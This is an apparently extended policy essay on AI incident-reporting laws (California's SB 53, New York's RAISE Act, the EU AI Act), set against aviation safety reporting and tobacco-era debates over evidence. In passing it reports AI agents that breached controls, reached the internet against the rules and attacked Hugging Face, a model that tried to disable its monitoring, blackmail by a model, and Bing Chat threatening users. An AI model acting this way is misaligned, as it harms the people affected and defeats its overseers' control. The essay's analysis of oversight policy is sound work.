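California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while giving government bodies the means to check. New York and Illinois have passed related laws. Illinois also requires outside safety audits, the first such requirement in the United States according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The European Union's AI Act creates a general duty to report, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it.

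| Law | What developers must report | To whom | How fast | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly report by the office |
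| EU AI Act and code of practice | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | No duty to publish reports |

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this leads to death or injury.
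- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in certain ways.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

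The attack on Hugging Face met none of these definitions, according to the state. Nobody died or was hurt, which rules out the first two kinds of incident. The fourth is arguable because the agents got around OpenAI's controls, but an official would have to decide whether this involved deception and how much it raised the risk of a catastrophe. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law's author, Scott Wiener, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

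The European rules might not have covered the attack either. The Act's duties apply to companies that put models on the European market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. But the code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a signatory's model. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part in the attack, and that might have triggered the deadline.

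None of these deadlines would have made Anthropic report the false police tip before late September, because they run only from when a developer learns of an incident or concludes that one has occurred. A company that monitors its models poorly will therefore have less to report. OpenAI, which opposed Wiener's 2024 bill, now supports a change that would help with this. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security.

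### Compared with aviation

The new laws borrow parts of aviation reporting, but none combines all the features that make the aviation system work.

| Feature | Aviation | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent receiver | NASA, which cannot punish pilots | In California, an emergency agency that does not impose fines; in New York and the EU, offices that oversee the rules |
| Protection for reporters | The FAA waives penalties for most accidental violations | California protects certain employees from retaliation; companies get no immunity |
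| Near misses | Yes | Largely outside the laws; a voluntary federal scheme covers them |
| Published lessons | Alerts, a newsletter and a public database | Yearly state summaries, and whatever companies choose to publish |
| Power to order a change | The FAA has it; NASA does not | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model; the United States has no general law |

The greatest difference is in who reports. A pilot who files a report with NASA usually describes his or her own mistake and gets something in return. SB 53 protects employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, which is useful if a company is hiding one. But the law gives the company no reward for candour, only a penalty if it fails to report. That works tolerably for disasters, which are hard to hide, but badly for close calls, because nobody outside the company will usually know there was anything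 to report.

The public can learn more from AI incidents than the reporting laws alone would suggest. OpenAI's report on the July attack is 37 pages long, and no state summary is likely to contain as much detail. But OpenAI chose what to include and when to publish. State summaries are yearly, so a model may be out of use by the time a summary describes it.

American officials have sometimes stopped a model without a specific law. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill, introduced the following month, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Congress had passed no AI law by the time it broke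 for the November elections.

An agency with the power to order changes may still not fix a hazard, as happened with the FAA at both Dulles and Reagan National. But an agency without that power can only pass warnings on to a company that may be in a hurry.

### Proposals for an AI equivalent

Proposals for AI reporting systems predate the July attack. In June 2025, experts convened by California's governor published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended that governments collect reports of harmful events involving AI. A year later, members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, even if the models had not yet used them (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

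After the attack, METR proposed independent investigations into the root causes of AI misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to interview staff, read complete records of what the agents did, run the models themselves to reproduce the behaviour, and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggests training models without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This resembles the NTSB's work more than NASA's, but AI investigators could rerun the system that failed, which the NTSB cannot do with a crashed plane.

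The federal government came closest to NASA's system in October. Its new Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and assigned a defence official to design the process. In the same month, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary practices with two security agencies. As Hoefer explains, the document covers near misses and gives companies channels for reporting them. The practices also include preserving evidence, finding the root cause and strengthening controls before restarting a system. NIST is not a regulator, so it could have a role similar to NASA's, but it shares the reports with security agencies and cannot promise immunity.

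Anthropic's draft federal bill is narrower. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk of specified disasters, and a federal judge could then suspend the model. The bill would also override some state laws, so it could weaken reporting in California even while adding a federal reporting duty.

### Objections

Companies worry that reporting incidents will expose secrets and invite lawsuits. A useful report describes what failed, what engineers knew and when. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Aviation handles this by protecting reports of honest mistakes but not of crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI could keep regulators from using a near-miss report against a company that filed it promptly, while leaving them free to investigate actual harm. Commercial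 secrets are easier to protect, because other developers can learn that a certain kind of isolation failed without seeing how a rival trains its models.

AI companies are also too few for anonymity to be a strong inducement to report. NASA can delete an airline's name from a report and leave readers with dozens of candidates. If only five or six companies train the most advanced models, mentioning an unusual test may immediately identify the company. On the other hand, a small group can share warnings directly, and a regulator can keep track of six companies without a database.

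Deliberate misuse is a harder problem. Aviation reports can concentrate on honest mistakes because pilots almost never try to crash, but criminals do try to use AI models for fraud and hacking. A published account of how somebody got round a safeguard could help others do the same. Software companies already deal with this by telling the maker of a faulty program first and the public later. When OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, OpenAI told the developers first, and they then released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw. An AI reporting scheme could delay publication in the same way, provided somebody limits the delay.

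People disagree about what counts as an incident. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says it had treated misalignment largely as a research question and described it in research publications. It first handled the Hugging Face attack as a security breach and only later as a case of misalignment. Public databases also have to decide what counts. An entry in the OECD's international monitor, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), explains whether the case is an incident or a hazard.

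The October federal guidance defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. No one outside the company has to be affected, let alone injured. If an attacker tricked the agent into those actions, the guidance treats the event as an ordinary cybersecurity matter. Companies may disagree about which actions are significant. But agents at OpenAI were reaching the internet against the rules by late May, so under this definition the company would probably have had an incident to report more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Because the guidance is voluntary, it could still have chosen not to report it.

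## AI: how much evidence rules should wait for

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad AI safety bill and wrote that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Several members of Congress had told him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. They were right, but a government that waits for such evidence cannot prevent the casualties. The newsletter Transformer said during the debate over the bill that ideally nobody would ever have that evidence.

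Almost everyone in this dispute wants policy to follow evidence, but they disagree about how much evidence is needed to justify a rule and who should have to produce it. Both sides cite the history of tobacco.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much proof repeats the tobacco companies' tactics. They print a line from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965 beside one from the 2024 letter to Newsom, and ask readers to guess which is which. The similar wording proves little, since people who sincerely want more evidence use the same words as people who are stalling.

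Their better argument is that waiting does not guarantee governments more evidence about AI, because companies hold much of it and choose what to release. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

A new kind of disaster also has no record until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the 1986 explosion, and Casper and colleagues say this record contributed to engineers neglecting warnings. By the exact version of the rule of three, nine successful flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28%.

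Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers can do with their AI systems, and *process* rules govern how they do it, often by making them document and disclose things. For food, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. Ignorance about a risk can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is also a reason to pass a process rule, because that rule can supply the missing information.

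They list 15 goals of the second kind, such as registering advanced models and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine, and the United States had fully met one by having a government institute that studies AI. None of the seven governments they examined fully required independent risk assessments.

A duty to document dangers would also change what companies write down. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to mention dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer may later show the emails to a jury. If every developer had to keep records of dangers and courts could compare them, a careless company would stand out.

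Casper and colleagues call the downside of a badly drawn registration rule practically negligible, because it would only mean extra paperwork for some firms. That seems right for registration, but a weak disclosure rule can do harm if it takes the place of a stronger one. The warning label required on American cigarettes from 1966 was also a process rule, and it delayed warnings in advertisements and helped the tobacco companies in court.

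### The case for a higher standard

Casper and colleagues were partly answering *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers. In it, they call for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the study that Newsom commissioned in the same month as his veto.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) say that cigarette companies drowned out independent research, and that publishing information is not enough unless outsiders can verify it. They also count experiments, computer models and historical comparisons as evidence. They write that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great harm.

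People on this side want evidence that is credible and helps someone decide what to do. They ask about *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. The 2025 biology trial measured what AI added beyond access to the internet alone. If the added risk is small, restricting AI will achieve little, and another remedy may work better. For example, checks by companies that sell biological materials could stop some attackers whether or not they had used AI.

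The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to acting on speculative estimates at all. In a passage from their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* that Casper and colleagues quote, they call it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. There are no past cases to check the estimate against. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about ten of them, but nobody can check a forecast of a single unprecedented event this way. If governments acted on such numbers, whoever made the most frightening guess would determine policy.

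An unprecedented event can still be predictable. Molina and Rowland predicted ozone loss from known chemistry before anyone had observed it. AI researchers can measure what models do in tests, but they have no equivalent of a reaction rate to connect those results to a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have good reason to distrust precise probabilities. That doesn't mean governments should hold back, because a probability that nobody can estimate may still be high.

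A simple calculation shows when the uncertainty matters. Suppose a rule costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, and prevents harm worth *B* if it is. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the rule is worth having when *pB* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*B*

If a ban would cost 40 units and prevent 100 units of harm, it is worth having only if *p* is above 40%. A disclosure rule might cost 1 unit and prevent 20, because it helps only when somebody acts on the information. It is worth having if *p* is above 5%. People whose estimates of *p* run from 10% to 30% should all support disclosure and oppose the ban, without having to agree on a number. But if estimates run from 0.01% to 90%, they fall on both sides of both thresholds, and the calculation doesn't show whether either rule is worth having. And if nobody would ever act on the information, *B* is zero and the disclosure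 rule isn't worth its cost.

This helps explain why the two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend rules that generate evidence, including whistleblower protection and reporting of harmful events. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends that governments build systems for leading developers to report evidence. The main remaining disagreement is over restrictions on the models themselves.

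### The evidence dilemma

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to the risks. The report makes no policy recommendations. Its writing group included Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor, and Narayanan was a senior adviser.

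Acting early has already caused one difficulty. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since improved models by letting them use more computing power while answering, so the amount used in training may be a poorer guide to what a model can do.

Waiting can also make a problem harder to fix. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the internet, whose designers built it for a small community of people who trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the connected machines, and it compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The weaknesses remained as the network grew into a commercial system that was much harder to redesign.

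The dilemma also depends on the assumption that waiting brings better evidence. Waiting brought very little evidence about leaded gasoline for forty years, because the companies paid for nearly all the research. A government can require research while it waits, or start with the cheapest restriction, as American agencies did when they banned CFCs in spray cans.

Better measurements may not settle the argument. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on environmental regulation, gives the example of radiation. Regulators have long assumed that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, however small, while others assume that doses below some threshold are harmless. The choice of assumption can change the estimated risk from small doses by orders of magnitude. In 2025 President Trump ordered the American nuclear regulator to reconsider its assumption, and according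 to the essay, the order cited no supporting evidence.

The essay recommends separating the question of how large a risk is from the question of what to do about it, a principle the National Academy of Sciences set out in 1983. An AI developer that chooses the test, interprets the result and decides whether to release the model answers both questions, so its choice of test can settle the release decision without anyone noticing.

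### Developers as the source of the evidence

Technology companies fund much of the research on AI, as cigarette makers once funded research on smoking. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a 2020 study that found 88% of AI faculty at a few prestigious universities had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them.

Casper and colleagues object that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 article had business ties that it did not list. The researchers have since disclosed ties of this kind. Readers should know about funding, but it does not make a result false. The article's argument, like Fisher's about smoking, has to be judged separately from its authors' interests.

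Researchers depend more on AI developers for access to what they study than they did on cigarette makers. Doll and Hill could question patients without a tobacco company's permission, and anyone could buy a cigarette and test it. Outsiders usually cannot see what data a company used to train a model, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of building a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also have internal models that are more capable than any they sell.

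Companies might also swamp regulators with technical material that nobody else can check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and legal sources.

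Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. But their data cover only what commenters cited and don't show whom officials believed. Earlier studies found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules, and companies can also shape research long before anyone cites it.

### Warnings that may serve the companies

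The tobacco comparison is weakest where AI companies publicise the dangers of their own products, because no cigarette maker in the 1950s publicly warned that its product might kill millions.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that talk of future catastrophe is a new way of avoiding regulation. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, he says that such talk distracts from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and that it suggests only the companies can control what they have built. In March 2023 some technology executives, including Elon Musk, signed a call for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. That September the president of the European Commission repeated a warning signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, then praised the industry's voluntary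 rules.

This argument relies mostly on timing. Historians know what tobacco executives intended because lawsuits opened their files, and Kayser-Bril has no comparable documents. Bommasani and colleagues explicitly say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives. Regulators and plaintiffs can also quote a company's warnings against it. A self-serving warning can still be true, and scientists with no product to sell give similar warnings.

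The companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026, which the executives of 2023 did not do, although it decided for itself when to resume. The record on legislation is mixed, since Anthropic's draft federal bill would also override some state laws. According to Bommasani and colleagues, weak federal cigarette rules blocked stronger state efforts in the same way.

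Casper and colleagues worry that companies play down risks, while Kayser-Bril worries that companies exaggerate them. Both could be right about the same company if it stresses distant dangers while disputing present ones. One way to find out is to see whether the company supports rules on both kinds of danger.

### Telling a sincere call for research from a delaying one

As a test, Transformer proposes that people who want evidence-based rules should say in advance what evidence would be enough. For instance, if a model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer would have to keep it away from terrorists. People who doubt that a model will ever be able to do this can still accept such an *if-then commitment*, because it has no effect unless a model gains that ability.

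Three more tests of sincerity follow from the history. Someone who sincerely wants research will let independent people do it, publish unfavorable results, and promise to act on them.

| Test | Cigarette companies | AI developers | Laws in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds stated in advance | None | Common, but each company sets its own | Mostly left to companies |
| Independent access | Outsiders could test the product, but not see internal research | Limited, usually on the company's terms | Illinois requires outside audits |
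| Unwelcome results published | Hidden until lawsuits opened the files | Sometimes | Incident reports go to officials, with little for the public |
| Commitment to act | A promise to put health first, with no trigger | Voluntary, and open to revision | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model; the United States has no general law |

AI developers have done much better than the cigarette companies at setting thresholds. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. At the end of that year, OpenAI said in its framework that it would halt development of a model that reached its "Critical" level until safeguards were good enough. Anthropic had not yet defined its levels above the third. A company can still pass this test by setting a threshold so high that no model will reach it. Bengio and colleagues also found no established way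 for anyone to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

Failing the test does not always show bad faith either. Researchers may decline to name a threshold because they do not trust the available evaluations, which is reasonable when models can recognise that some of these are evaluations.

Independent access is much weaker, as the limits on METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI showed. AI companies have a better record of disclosing unwelcome results than tobacco companies did. Anthropic publicised its own model's blackmail, and OpenAI reported that its o1 model tried to disable its monitoring in 5% of runs of one test. But outsiders can't count the results a company withholds, so disclosure works properly as a test only if the obligation to publish is in place before the company knows the results.

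The best evidence that AI companies are sincere is that they have sometimes acted without proof of danger. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Tobacco companies, by contrast, treated every remaining doubt as a reason to carry on.

Transformer expected companies to break such promises under competitive pressure unless somebody enforced them. It preferred a law that would require developers to write and keep if-then commitments but leave the details to them, because officials did not yet know enough to write good commitments themselves. The bill Newsom vetoed would have done this.

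Governments can also stall by calling for evidence. Newsom received his study nine months after the veto, and SB 53 took effect about half a year later, a much shorter delay than the decades seen with tobacco. The wait still had a downside if the vetoed bill would have made developers more careful in the meantime.
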